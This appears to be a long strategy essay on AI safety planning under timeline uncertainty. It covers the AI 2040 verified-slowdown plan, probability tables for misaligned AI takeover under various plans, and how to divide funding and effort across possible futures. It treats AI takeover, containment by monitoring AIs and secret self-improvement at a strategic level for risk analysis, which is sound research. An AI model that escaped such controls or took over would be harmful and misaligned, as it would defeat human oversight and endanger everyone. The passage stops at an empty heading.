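Plan A is a slowdown that the US and China can check without trusting each other. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, and Scott Alexander (2026), in *Introducing Plan A*, a blogger who contributed to the project, describe these main steps:

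1. In 2029 the owners of large data centres and their suppliers declare their purchases and sales, and each country inspects the other's sites. Companies can go on running existing models but pause the training of new ones, while the two sides fit devices that can confirm the pause.
2. In 2030 training resumes in monitored data centres. Companies publish nearly all of their research, and both countries raise a shared ceiling on capabilities at the same rate.
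3. In 2035 AI matches top human experts in every field, and development pauses again. Companies keep the systems in secured data centres, where AIs from other companies monitor them, and use them for alignment research.
4. In 2040, if regulators are confident in the results, a careful scale-up to superintelligence begins.

The pace is a compromise. If development goes too fast, nobody will have solved alignment in time, but if it goes too slowly, the agreement may collapse first. Alexander points out that the New START arms treaty expired in 2026 and that the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. The team expects about 1.5% of existing chips to escape tracking, and calculates that a country hiding them would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

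Plans B, C and D do without the agreement with China, while Plan S requires a more demanding one. Under Plan B, the US sabotages China's AI projects to widen its own lead and spends the extra time on safety. Under Plan C, the leading company gives up part of its lead for safety, and a variant, C+, adds domestic regulation. Plan D is a race at nearly full speed, with a small share of resources, at least 1%, going to safety. Plan S stops the development of more capable AI for at least a few years.

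Eli Lifland compares the plans in a supplement, *Comparing Possible Plans*. Hamamoto reproduces Lifland's median estimates, which assume that someone attempts each plan from early 2029. The last column gives the range of five authors' probabilities that each plan is what actually happens.

| Plan | From automated coder to AI capable of takeover | Chance of avoiding misaligned takeover | Chance that the plan happens |
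|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | About 6 years | 72% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China | 2–3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+: domestic regulation | About 1.5 years | 45% | 8–25% |
| C: spend the company's lead | About 1.1 years | 40% | 10–20% |
| D: race | About 1 year | 25% | 25–50% |

Lifland has little confidence in the exact numbers but is confident that Plan A is much better than Plans B to D. All five authors think Plan D is the most likely. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, 80,000 Hours' interview with Kokotajlo, gives Plan A a somewhat higher chance of 5–20%, perhaps because that range includes anything similar to Plan A.

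The most useful disagreement is about Plan C, which Larsen and Kokotajlo think would end in a misaligned takeover about 70% of the time. Lifland and his co-author Romeo Dean say about half, Halstead about a third and Greenblatt about 20%. They all worked on the same scenario with the same dates, so much of this gap probably comes from different views on how hard alignment is, and better forecasts of when AI will arrive would do little to settle it. Greenblatt expects a few months of careful work to remove most of the danger. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that it would probably take more than a year, and that even a decade might not be enough for human researchers working without AI.

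A separate disagreement concerns Plan S, which Lifland's table leaves out. *AI 2040* is sympathetic to a halt and grants that it would be simpler to run, and so easier for inexpert regulators to get right. But it expects the halt to collapse within a decade or so, with less safety research done by then than under Plan A. Someone who expects a US-China deal to last, or who thinks alignment is very hard, has reason to prefer Plan S.

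#### What Plan A could cost

Mowshowitz, who wants people to take Plan A seriously but doesn't endorse it, says that enacting it would be a very large mistake if superintelligence was never coming before 2050. Naam, whom he quotes, calls the plan a recipe for authoritarianism and argues that its controls on computing and research violate at least the spirit of the US constitution's protections for speech and against searches. A planner who expects superintelligence to arrive late could accept everything the team says about an early arrival and still oppose Plan A.

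Plan A could also do harm in the future it was written for. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* considers what would happen if the deal broke down. The countries would have paused software progress in about 2030, but total computing power would have grown about 100-fold by 2033 and roughly another 100-fold by 2040. If the race restarted then, it would be much faster than the one the deal had prevented.

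*AI 2040*'s answer is to make the new computing power easy to destroy. China would build its new data centres in Canada and the US would build its own in Mongolia, where neither could easily defend them. If the deal failed, each country would destroy its own machines before the other could seize them. This depends on governments following through during a crisis. A government that adopted only half of the plan might have the extra chips but no way to destroy them. Greenblatt, however, expects partial versions of Plan A to do fairly well, as long as they keep the verification and very strong transparency.

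### Strategies that change which future arrives

In the invented example, planners can't affect the chance of the short future. This is wrong for many real strategies. People who campaign for Plan A, for example, are trying to make the Plan A future more likely. Someone might have to choose between joining that campaign and taking a job at an AI company, where they could make Plan D a little safer.

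On Lifland's medians, the chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover is 72% under Plan A and 25% under Plan D. If the campaign moves one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A, the overall chance of avoiding takeover rises by 1% of the 47-point difference, or 0.47 percentage points. If Plan D is 30% likely and the work inside the company raises its success rate from 25% to 27%, the overall chance rises by 30% of two points, or 0.6 points. The company job would then add slightly more than the campaign. If it raised Plan D's success rate by only 1.5 points, it would add 0.45 points, slightly less than the campaign.

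The comparison also depends on whose estimates the person uses. The authors' estimates of the chance of avoiding takeover range from 70% to 81% for Plan A, and from 10% (Kokotajlo) to 55% (Greenblatt) for Plan D. Moving one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A therefore raises the overall chance of avoiding takeover by at least 0.6 points on Kokotajlo's estimates and at most 0.26 points on Greenblatt's. Even if they agreed on how much probability a campaign would move, its benefit would be more than twice as large on Kokotajlo's estimates.

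Nobody has measured how much work either gain would take. A single campaign may have no noticeable effect on relations between the US and China, and a team of ten may not be able to make a race two points safer. But the sum shows that planners need to estimate how a strategy changes the odds of each future, as well as how well it would do in each one. If Build trained officials who later slowed AI development, it would make the long future, where it does best, more likely. A strategy can also make a worse future more likely. Campos feared that public warnings would do this if they brought governments into the race.

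### One long chain or several routes

In a detailed plan for a single future, each step often depends on the one before it. Advocates of "breadth-first" plans argued in 2026 that AI safety relies too heavily on such plans, because one false assumption can make the whole plan fail. By their count, the safety plan that Google published in April 2025 depends on at least eight conditions. If eight conditions are independent and each has a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all of them hold is about 43% (0.9⁸).

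A breadth-first plan combines actions that rely on different conditions. One action might work only if AI companies cooperate, a second might work without them if governments act, and a third might need neither. If three independent actions each have a 50% chance of working, there is an 87.5% chance that at least one works, since all three fail only one time in eight. A plan that needs eight independent steps to succeed, each with a 90% chance, works about 43% of the time, or half as often.

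Real conditions are rarely independent, and correlation weakens both results. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, and each condition in the chain holds 99% of the time if it is easy and 81% if it is hard. The average is still 90%, but all eight conditions hold 92% of the time in the easy case and 19% in the hard one, which averages 55%. Now suppose each of the three routes works 80% of the time if alignment is easy and 20% if it is hard. At least one works 99% of the time in the easy case and 49% in the hard one, which averages 74%.

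| | Independent | Partly correlated | Perfectly correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight conditions at 90%, all of them needed | 43% | 55% | 90% |
| Three routes at 50%, one of them needed | 87.5% | 74% | 50% |

With perfect correlation, the chain is a much better plan. Three programmes therefore offer little protection if they all need access to the same company's models, because they will tend to fail together.

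Strategies for specific scenarios can do better than strategies that fail independently of each other, because planners can design them to fail under different conditions. Sprint and Build are such a pair, because whichever future arrives, one of the two is suited to it.

The case for separate strategies also depends on one success being enough. If five companies are racing, a safety method that works at one of them doesn't stop another from building a misaligned AI. All five have to succeed, as with a plan in which every step must work. A technique that only careful companies adopt has this problem, but an agreement or regulator that binds every company avoids it.

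One way to find routes that fail separately is to sort futures by who controls the development of the most advanced AI. This gives four trajectories:

- **Off switch and halt.** Countries build the technical and legal means to monitor AI development and stop it, and eventually they do stop it.
- **National project.** The US government tries to build superintelligence before anyone else and to control it.
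- **Light touch.** Governments regulate little and leave development to companies.
- **Threat of sabotage.** Countries deter one another from racing ahead by threatening to interfere, whether by quietly corrupting a training run or by attacking data centres.

A national project and a light touch both need someone to solve alignment quickly, so both would probably fail if alignment is hard. A halt needs cooperation between rival countries but no early solution to alignment, so it complements the other two. Threats of sabotage need less trust than a halt, but each country must be able to detect a rival's project in time. Building an off switch makes sense even before anyone has decided to use it, and people who doubt that AI will escape human control might still want it as a defence against terrorism.

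### Thin budgets and clashing plans

Dividing a fixed budget among several plans leaves each with less money, and how much this matters depends on what each plan can achieve with its share. Suppose the planner in the invented example gives half the budget to Sprint and half to Build. If half the money achieves half the effect, the pair scores 3 in the short future and 4.5 in the long one, while General scores 4 in both. If the planner funds the best projects first and half the money achieves 70% of the effect, the pair scores 4.2 and 6.3. The pair beats General in both futures whenever half the money achieves more than two-thirds of the effect.

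Some work, by contrast, achieves little when the effort behind it is divided. A scheme to verify a treaty is worth little if it can account for only half of the world's chips, and a team of six may achieve nothing as two teams of three. A small institute will often face this problem, and the field as a whole will face it less often.

Plans can also undercut one another, as can particular safety measures. If the US sabotaged China's data centres under Plan B, it would have much more trouble negotiating Plan A afterwards. *AI 2040* also warns that a government might carry out the sabotage but skip the slowdown that was supposed to justify it.

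But some plans can make others easier to adopt. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubts that Plan A would work as written, because he expects people and AI systems working together on alignment to settle on wrong answers. He still thinks attempting it could produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to Plan S. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project team suggested starting with domestic regulation and then expanding it into an international agreement. Chinese developers learn a great deal from American models, so slowing US companies would slow China too. On this view C+ is a first step towards Plan A. Planners can reduce the conflict by starting with measures that keep other plans possible and holding off on measures that rule them out, such as sabotage.

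### Futures that nobody described

Reality may match none of the scenarios. A reader of the AI Futures Project announcement pointed out that *AI 2040* has no plan in which the US government takes over the AI companies, although the government has legal powers it could use and many voters might approve. If that happened, a strategy built on persuading company leaders would quickly lose much of its value. Finer categories help only a little. Lifland already divides Plan C in two and scores two versions of Plan B, and with each further division, planners have another strategy to write and less money for each.

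Parts of a strategy can still be useful in a future that differs from its scenario. If China proposed a deal first, or a crisis came in 2028 instead of 2029, negotiators could still use the work on counting and inspecting chips. Alexander cites the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens only in crises, and that whoever has a plausible plan ready shapes the future. Writing out a strategy in detail also exposes its weaknesses. The *AI 2040* team believes that most AI policy proposals prove unworkable when someone tries to write a plausible story in which they succeed. Supporters of a broad programme of evaluation and monitoring can avoid that test for years, because they rarely have to say what happens after an evaluator finds something alarming.

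Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, is uneasy about committing to any one scenario. In comments that Mowshowitz quotes, he says he would be closer to the *AI 2040* camp if he were confident that superintelligence was coming in 2030, and would join its critics if he were confident that AI was a normal technology. He doesn't know which is true, so he supports work that is worth doing either way, such as secure hardware and pandemic defences. Mowshowitz agrees that this work is good but thinks it would be far from enough if superintelligence arrived.

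Buterin also proposes that the two sides agree in advance on warning signs, such as unemployment above 25%, that would make everyone more open to a slowdown. Mowshowitz would welcome such a deal but doubts that anyone would honour it, because people have repeatedly rushed past events they once considered obvious red lines.

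## The case for dividing effort by likelihood and effect

Planners who, like Buterin, are unsure when superintelligence will come could fund several strategies and divide their effort among possible futures. A future should get more effort if it is more likely, or if work aimed at it would achieve more. The field as a whole would then cover many futures, while most people and organisations specialise in one.

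Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, made an early case for dividing effort between possible futures. He compared AI that arrives within two decades with AI that arrives in the five decades after that, and thought they needed quite different work. In his view, if AI is coming soon, researchers should work directly on the technical problem and make assumptions about what kind of AI it will be. If it is coming later, they can spend years recruiting others first. He leaned towards separate efforts for the two futures rather than a search for one strategy that would handle both.

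### Ord's argument

Ord's Forethought essay is a fuller and more recent defence. On Kokotajlo's forecast, even someone who planned for the most likely US presidential term would have nearly a two-in-three chance of being wrong. Ord also warns against using uncertainty as an excuse to pick a convenient date. He compares a minister who does this to a mayor who hears that the nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Waiting for the uncertainty to resolve is no better, because it probably won't resolve until events are under way and only crude responses are left.

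His remedy is to hedge by giving early arrival somewhat more effort than its probability alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for it. He wants governments, universities and civil society to hedge much more. But he thinks that people who already work on AI safety are hedging strongly, and may have gone beyond hedging to betting on early arrival. He isn't sure, because it is hard to see all the work in the field. His evidence is mostly that he hears many more pleas for work aimed at very short timelines than for work aimed at long ones.

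Ord's example of a five-year book shows why he worries. The risk of being late removes a fifth of the book's expected value, but that loss is small if the book is several times better than the author's next best project. Ord hesitated to write *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, because he thought AGI might be too close. He now considers it one of the best things he has done. Giving What We Can, which he founded with the philosopher Will MacAskill in 2009 to encourage charitable giving, has grown to more than 10,000 members. Both successes were chosen with hindsight, and many books and organisations fail for reasons unrelated to AI.

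Ord grants that direct work on AI safety is worth more now, while few people do it, and that this sometimes outweighs the risk of finishing late. Overall, he guesses that people whose best option takes five to ten years should stick with it in about half of cases.

### How large each share should be

Ord doesn't work out the shares, but Cotton-Barratt's model offers a way to. When people don't know how hard a problem is, even to the nearest factor of ten, each doubling of effort adds roughly the same amount to the chance of solving it. Going from 10 researchers to 20 helps about as much as going from 100 to 200. The chance of success therefore rises with the logarithm of total effort, and the value of one more researcher is inversely proportional to the number already at work.

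Suppose a future has probability p and receives a share x of the effort, and let v measure how much a given percentage increase in effort achieves there. The planner wants to maximise

p₁v₁ ln(x₁) + p₂v₂ ln(x₂), where x₁ + x₂ = 1.

A little more effort adds p₁v₁/x₁ per unit in one future and p₂v₂/x₂ in the other. If those amounts differ, the planner can gain by moving effort towards the future with the larger amount, so the amounts are equal at the best split. Each future's share of effort is then proportional to its probability times its value.

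If the short future in the invented example has a 30% chance and the long one 70%, multiplying these by Sprint's value of 6 and Build's value of 8 gives 1.8 and 5.6. (This ignores the 1 point that Sprint scores in the long future.) Sprint therefore gets about 24% of the effort and Build about 76%. With constant returns, a planner who maximised expected value would give Build everything. The shares also change gradually with the odds. Sprint gets 33% when the short future has a 40% chance, and 64% when it has a 70% chance.

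These shares apply to the whole field's combined effort. Suppose 100 researchers are split equally between the two futures, and a new funder can pay for ten more. The best split of 110 researchers would put about 27 on Sprint, which already has 50, so all ten should join Build. The new funder's grants would look like an extreme bet that AGI is distant, but they would bring the field closer to the best split.

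Logarithms are a poor guide to very small shares. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, the formula assigns some effort to every future, however unlikely. A real planner would drop a future whose share was too small to support one useful project.

#### When to add work that pays in every future

General can belong in the portfolio even though it isn't the best strategy in either future. Suppose an hour of General does as much good in the short future as a fraction a of an hour of Sprint, and as much in the long future as a fraction b of an hour of Build. At the best split between Sprint and Build, the next hour of each has the same expected value. An hour of General counts in both futures, so its expected value is a + b times as large. The planner should add General whenever a + b is more than 1. This condition doesn't depend on the probabilities of the two futures because the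 split between Sprint and Build already reflects them.

If we use the example's scores to compare units of effort, a unit of General is worth two-thirds of a unit of Sprint in the short future and half a unit of Build in the long one. These fractions add up to about 1.17, so General qualifies. It replaces Sprint completely, and the best division becomes about 49% General and 51% Build. The long future then gets as much effective effort as before, and the short future gets a third more. In practice, General's best projects would run out too, and some of the money would go back to Sprint.

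### Dividing effort without agreed odds

Planners can still have a reason to divide their effort even if they refuse to assign probabilities to the futures. Manski (2025), in *Diversified Treatment under Ambiguity*, discusses planners who must treat many people without knowing which treatment is best. In an earlier paper, Manski showed how minimax regret can lead such a planner to give different people different treatments.

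Minimizing the larger regret also splits the money in the example. Suppose returns are constant, so that half the money achieves half the effect, and a share s goes to Sprint and the rest to Build. The portfolio scores 6s in the short future and 8 − 7s in the long one, so its regrets are 6 − 6s and 7s. The larger regret is smallest when the two are equal, at s = 6/13, or about 46% of the money in Sprint.

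| Division of the budget | Short score | Long score | Largest regret | Expected value, with a 30% chance of the short future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All General | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 46% Sprint, 54% Build | 2.8 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| 75% General, 25% Build | 3 | 5 | 3 | 4.4 |
| All Build | 0 | 8 | 6 | 5.6 |

The pair of specialised strategies has a largest regret of 3.2, compared with 4 for General. The pair falls just short of the standard of 3 points in every future, although an equal split between the two strategies would meet it. The portfolio with the smallest largest regret is three-quarters General and one-quarter Build. It beats the pair in both futures, but a planner who compares only an entirely robust agenda with an entirely specialised one will miss it.

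*Even Allocation Strategy under High Model Ambiguity* summarises a related finance result by Georg Pflug, Alois Pichler and David Wozabal. When investors are extremely unsure about every option, and about equally unsure about each, dividing their money evenly comes close to maximising the worst-case expected return. The result is of limited use for AI safety because planners aren't equally ignorant about every future. They know much more about who would build AGI in 2028 than in 2045.

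#### Fixed costs and specialists

Fixed costs can reverse the comparison with General. Suppose each programme has to spend 20% of the total budget on managers, equipment and training before it achieves anything. Running both Sprint and Build then takes 40% of the budget in fixed costs, while running General alone takes 20%. The pair's largest regret rises from 3.2 to about 4.2, which is worse than General's 4. The two options have the same largest regret when each programme's fixed cost is about 17% of the budget.

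Expertise also takes years to build. *Sentient welfare across three futures* advises the community against committing entirely to one future, but says individuals are often better off specialising. It claims that in most fields, returns to effort don't diminish for over 80,000 person-hours, roughly a whole career. That number isn't based on a study, but the general point is hard to dispute. Someone who splits each week evenly between Chinese AI policy and securing model weights will probably be mediocre at both.

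Specialists need to coordinate. 80,000 Hours' *Doing good together* recommends that people who share a goal pass opportunities to whoever is best placed to use them. A researcher working on long timelines who hears of an opening at an AI company, for example, could pass it to a colleague working on short ones. The field also needs to know how it currently divides its effort between timelines, which Delaney suggests analysing.

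### How much work in each future is worth

The values of 6 and 8 are invented, and people disagree about the real ratio as much as they disagree about dates. In *Timelines to what?*, tlevin (2026) argues that the most important dates are those of the decisions that will shape AI's effects, which may come before or after any particular technical milestone. The essay takes Greenblatt's rough estimates of how much of the total importance falls in each period and adjusts them for leverage.

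| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage multiplier | Share after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

One reason for the multipliers is that few people are working on the problem now, whereas world leaders may be working on it later. Another is that work is easier to target at the near future, because we probably know which companies, techniques and politicians will be involved.

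tlevin applies the table to a student who could spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree that would make them 40% more effective in each year from 2029 to 2036. Before the adjustment, the student gives up 15 points of importance and gains 40% of 45, or 18, so the degree is worthwhile. After it, they give up 44 points and gain about 17. The answer changes as soon as the early multiplier exceeds 1.2, so even a modest advantage for short timelines would be enough to keep this student out of university.

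The evidence for a multiplier of 3 is weak. tlevin took it from the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey, and says it may be completely wrong. Using it directly in the allocation rule would also count neglect twice, because part of the multiplier comes from the small number of people now working on short timelines, and the rule already accounts for crowding by dividing by total effort. The adjusted shares still give a rough comparison for the field's present effort, which the essay says is probably not far off. Ord suspects the field leans too far towards the near term, though neither view is based on a measurement.

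#### Forethought's estimates

In January 2026, Mia Taylor and MacAskill had already questioned the idea that short timelines offer more leverage. Their note for Forethought compares futures in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They separate two kinds of work:

- **Preventing AI takeover.** Its value is the reduction in takeover risk multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover.
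- **Improving the future if there is no takeover**, for example by preventing a coup. Its value is the improvement multiplied by the chance of avoiding takeover.

Most arguments about leverage consider only how much a person can reduce the risk of an AI takeover, but preventing one achieves less if a dictator then seizes power. To estimate how good the future would be, Taylor and MacAskill assume that most of its expected value lies in a small range of nearly ideal outcomes. They multiply four probabilities, each conditional on there being no AI takeover and on the steps above it in the table going well.

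| Chance of | Taylor: 2027, 2035, 2045 | MacAskill: 2027, 2035, 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a world in which fewer than 20 people control almost everything | 76%, 80%, 75% | 80.1%, 86.5%, 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes, such as war or engineered pandemics | 97%, 96%, 95% | 98.5%, 97%, 95.5% |
| Giving power to people with good enough values | 57%, 65%, 55% | 16%, 19.5%, 13.7% |
| Avoiding serious mistakes in how people revise or reconcile their values | 50%, 55%, 40% | 34.5%, 41.6%, 40.1% |
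| **Published product** | **0.21, 0.27, 0.14** | **0.044, 0.068, 0.043** |

(Taylor's four figures for 2045 actually multiply to about 0.16.)

The top row shows how they reason. If automation comes in 2027, Taylor gives China a 10% chance of gaining a decisive advantage over everyone else and the US an 85% chance. Taylor puts the chance that a tiny group then takes control at about 50% in China and 22% in the US, so the total risk is roughly 24%. If automation comes in 2035, the US risk falls to 10%, because a slower takeoff gives people more time to prevent a coup. If it comes in 2045, the US risk is 7%, but China's chance of gaining the advantage rises to 50%, which cancels the improvement. This is why both authors rate 2035 highest.

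MacAskill's figure for 2027 is only about a fifth of Taylor's, but the choice between dates depends on the ratios. On Taylor's estimates, the future is worth 29% more if automation comes in 2035 than if it comes in 2027, and on MacAskill's it is worth 54% more. Someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 future should therefore concentrate on 2027 only if they could cut it by more than about 1.3 or 1.5 points there. (That assumes the two futures are equally likely.)

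The adjustment is modest in the invented example. If the short future stands for 2027 and the long one for 2035, Sprint's 24% share falls to 20% with Taylor's figures and 17% with MacAskill's. Raising the chance of the short future from 30% to 40% would change the share more than either adjustment.

Taylor and MacAskill give different advice to people with different resources. They suggest that researchers and policy specialists who already know the field well focus on shorter timelines, because these people can plausibly pass the threshold. Funders probably can't, because a shortage of skilled people would limit what money could do by 2027. By 2035, new organisations would have had time to grow, and donors might be able to pay for large numbers of AI systems to do research under human control. Taylor and MacAskill tentatively advise people who want to improve the future beyond preventing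 takeover to focus on 2045, because the world is more likely to have avoided takeover if AI research is automated late.

Taylor and MacAskill strongly doubt their numbers. They say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have ranked the short future first. They initially expected longer timelines to be better, and changed their minds largely after thinking about China. Someone who doubts that China will catch up, or that a Chinese lead would be so much worse, would reach a different ranking. They regard their main contribution as the reminder to count the value of the future at all, which still applies even if every number in the table is wrong.

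#### Considerations outside the estimates

Delaney lists further reasons for each side without trying to weigh them. Many people in AI safety are early in their careers and will have more influence if AGI comes later. Some work, such as building a movement or negotiating certain treaties, has to be done one step at a time. People who think the Trump administration is unusually unlikely to regulate AI may have more success under a later government.

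Where to focus also depends on how dangerous someone thinks AI is. If the overall risk is low, most of it may come from AI arriving unusually early, which favors working on that case. If the risk is very high, humanity may survive mostly in the slow futures, so it makes sense to work on those. Both can be right because the same improvement in the odds raises the chance of success most when that chance is near 50%. If a project improves the odds of success by 10%, a 50% chance rises by about 2.4 percentage points, while a 5% or 95% chance rises by less than half a point.

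| | Chance of success if AI comes soon | Chance of success if AI comes later | Where the project does more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 50% | 95% | Soon, by about five times |
| Pessimist | 5% | 50% | Later, by about five times |

Disagreement about the difficulty of alignment can therefore reverse the best division of the budget.

### Betting on one future

If leverage differs enough between futures, the best portfolio puts all effort into one of them. The usual argument for betting on early arrival is that other people will do far more work on later futures. Cotton-Barratt compared the value of extra work on the two futures by multiplying three ratios: how likely early arrival is compared with late arrival, how well people can target their work now, and how much more total work the late future will receive. Median estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute were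 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, work on early arrival was about three times as valuable as work on late arrival, even though the researchers thought early arrival much less likely.

The same reasoning can raise Sprint's share above 24%. Suppose the planner has 100 units to spend now and will receive another 200 if the short future doesn't happen. Build can use that later money, but Sprint can't. In that case, the best plan is to spend 73 of the first 100 units on Sprint. If the later amount is more than about 311 units, Sprint should get all of the first 100.

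That assumption is plausible. According to Forethought, the effective altruism community, which pays for much AI safety work, has historically grown by 10–25% a year. Even at 10%, years three to ten would bring more than six times the resources of the first two years combined. A planner who believed this model would put the whole current budget into Sprint and start Build in year three.

The weak point is the assumption that later money can replace early work on Build, since nobody can buy ten years of experience in year nine. Cotton-Barratt therefore tried a second model, in which early work attracts more work and the total grows exponentially. In that model, work on the later future was about one and a half times as valuable as work on the earlier one. He thought the truth lay somewhere between the models and concluded that neither future was worth hundreds of times more than the other.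 An excellent project for one would therefore often beat an ordinary project for the other. He slightly favoured more work on early arrival.

His inputs were very uncertain. Multiplying all the lowest estimates in the first model makes early work worth about an eighth as much as late work, while multiplying all the highest makes it worth about 150 times as much. The estimates are also eleven years old. The researchers thought AI was four or five times as likely to arrive after 2035 as before it, a ratio few forecasters would give today. Updating it would strengthen the case for early work, but the field has also grown since 2015, and work on early arrival is less neglected.

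Long-term research may still have value if AI comes soon. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that people could give an unfinished research agenda to capable AI systems, which might complete decades of human work quickly. Without an agenda, humans would have to rely more on the AI's judgement about what to study. This would give Build some value in the short future and weaken the case for abandoning it. But the AI would have to be capable and trustworthy enough to do the work before anything goes badly wrong.

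Pessimists who see no hope under short timelines may act as though AGI will come late, because only then could their work make a difference. This is sensible when it rests on one assumption with a reasonable probability, but it becomes dangerous when people add a convenient assumption for every obstacle. Someone who plans for late AGI, a cooperative government and easy alignment, each with an independent 30% chance, is working on a future with a probability below 3%. To be as valuable as ordinary work, theirs would need to be about 37 times as effective in that future as ordinary work is on average across all futures.

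Betting on early arrival has a different drawback. Cotton-Barratt pointed out that if AI arrives late, people who spent twenty years preparing for early AI will look foolish, even if they were right to prepare. He thought the fear of looking foolish might leave too few people working on early arrival, whereas Ord now worries that there may be too many. The field changed enormously between the two essays, so both could have been right when they wrote.

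### Spending now or later

Funders must also decide how much to spend this year and how much to save. Saving is mostly a bet on longer timelines, since money still unspent when AGI arrives has no value. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models this choice.

One model of AI safety spending has a single funder who controls all the money and wants to maximise the chance that AGI goes well. Each year the funder spends some of it on research and some on influence over AI developers, and invests the rest. Returns to research diminish steeply, so doubling a year's spending produces only about 23% more progress. Influence becomes more expensive as competitors arrive, and half of it disappears in less than three years. The probability of success follows an S-shaped curve, so preparation adds little at first, then a lot, then little again. The funder may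 also get a warning shortly before AGI and can then spend quickly.

The table gives the best average share of capital to spend each year from 2022 to 2030, for three median dates of AGI.

| Difficulty of making AGI go well | 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were spending at most 3% a year at the time. Compared with spending a constant 4% a year, the best schedule raised the model's measure of success by 12–39% when the median date for AGI was 2030, but by only 2–12% when it was 2050. Spending too slowly is therefore a much worse mistake if AGI comes early.

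The S-shaped curve also explains why richer funders should spend faster. A funder with ten times the money can go straight to the steep part of the curve. One with a tenth of the money faces the fixed-cost problem again, and should save until it can afford to get there.

Cook and Corlouer found that funders who expect AGI soon should only occasionally save money in case it comes late. Saving made sense if success was very unlikely at first but a few decades of preparation could reach the point where more work quickly raises the odds, and if influence would remain affordable or wasn't very important. Spending heavily at once was sometimes best even for funders with a median of 2050, if research couldn't replace influence and influence was about to become expensive or faded quickly. A warning that let funders spend 20% of their money in the final year raised the measure of success by 56%, so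 they have good reason to prepare emergency projects in advance.

*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* finds that the best spending rate never exceeds 5% a year, about the bottom of Cook and Corlouer's range, even with an aggressive timeline. It describes its own model as wrong, though perhaps still useful. A reader of *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* wondered whether Cook and Corlouer's model was discredited because spending in its results peaks after the single most likely date for AGI. This can happen when money grows faster than the chance of AGI declines.

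The model's roughly 40 inputs are also fragile, and Cook says he sometimes spent only five minutes on one. The estimate of available money relied on a total for the effective altruism community, more than half of which was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed the next month. The 2% annual discount for other catastrophes was far too small to cover that risk, and a larger discount would have favoured spending sooner.

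Cook and Corlouer think the model's biggest weakness, especially for long timelines, is that it ignores other people's research. If universities and governments will do most of the work by 2050, one funder's savings may hardly matter. The model also assumes that spending can't delay AGI. Donors to a campaign for Plan A mainly want that delay, so the model leaves out most of the benefit they hope for.

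## How much of the same work helps in every future

In the invented example, General does between half and two-thirds as much good as the strategy designed for whichever future arrives. Planners who follow one agenda lose almost nothing if the fractions for real projects are close to 1, but they lose a lot if the fractions are close to zero or if work that helps in one future does harm in another. Nobody has measured these fractions, but we can look at what people who expect very different futures recommend.

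### Where two opposing camps agree

The best test so far is Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement from November 2025. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen, who worked on AI 2027, think superintelligence will probably arrive within ten years. Their co-authors Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists, wrote the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did, and think people will outperform the best AIs in many jobs for at least another 50 years. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini brought the two sides together and wrote the first draft. Three of the six had spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none.

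The statement has eleven points of agreement. "Strong AGI" here means AI that can do almost everything top humans can, including learning and adapting, but faster and more cheaply.

| What they agree on | What they still dispute |
|---|---|
| AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI | How close strong AGI is |
| Strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal | Whether companies can build it in the lab, or only through slow feedback from the real world |
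| AI will probably soon match experts on most existing benchmarks | How much those scores reveal about real jobs |
| Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029, and AI may still fail at simple tasks such as booking a flight | Whether such failures end within ten years or much later |
| AI will matter at least as much as the internet | Whether something far more important follows soon afterwards |
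| Alignment is unsolved, so nobody should rely on it as the only defence | Whether other controls could contain strong AGI |
| AIs must not make important decisions or run critical systems | Nothing for current AIs, though the AI 2027 side might hand over some decisions once it had rigorous evidence of safety |
| Companies should disclose their safety measures and admit independent auditors | – |
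| Governments need experts who can track AI | – |
| The spread of AI through the economy is generally good | – |
| A secret burst of AI self-improvement would be dangerous | Whether such a burst is possible, or a lack of real-world data would stop it |

The forecasts soon became outdated, since Lifland and colleagues now think AI could well surpass top experts before 2028. But the policy points didn't depend on when that happens, so the new forecasts give neither side a reason to drop them.

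The eleven points of agreement cover a narrow range. Most of the policies would help outsiders find out what AI companies are doing. The six writers don't say what a government should do when an auditor finds something alarming, and they don't endorse a halt, a treaty or limits on open models. The two sides would also divide a budget differently. Narayanan and Kapoor think alignment is one useful protection among several, whereas the AI 2027 side expects the other protections to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

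*Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) looks for agreement at a higher level. It names two prerequisites for benefiting from AI: a society in which humans keep meaningful agency alongside it, and enough stability between rival powers to build that society. Almost everyone can accept both, but supporters of a national race and of a halt could each claim their plan provides them.

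### Resilience and the cost of drastic measures

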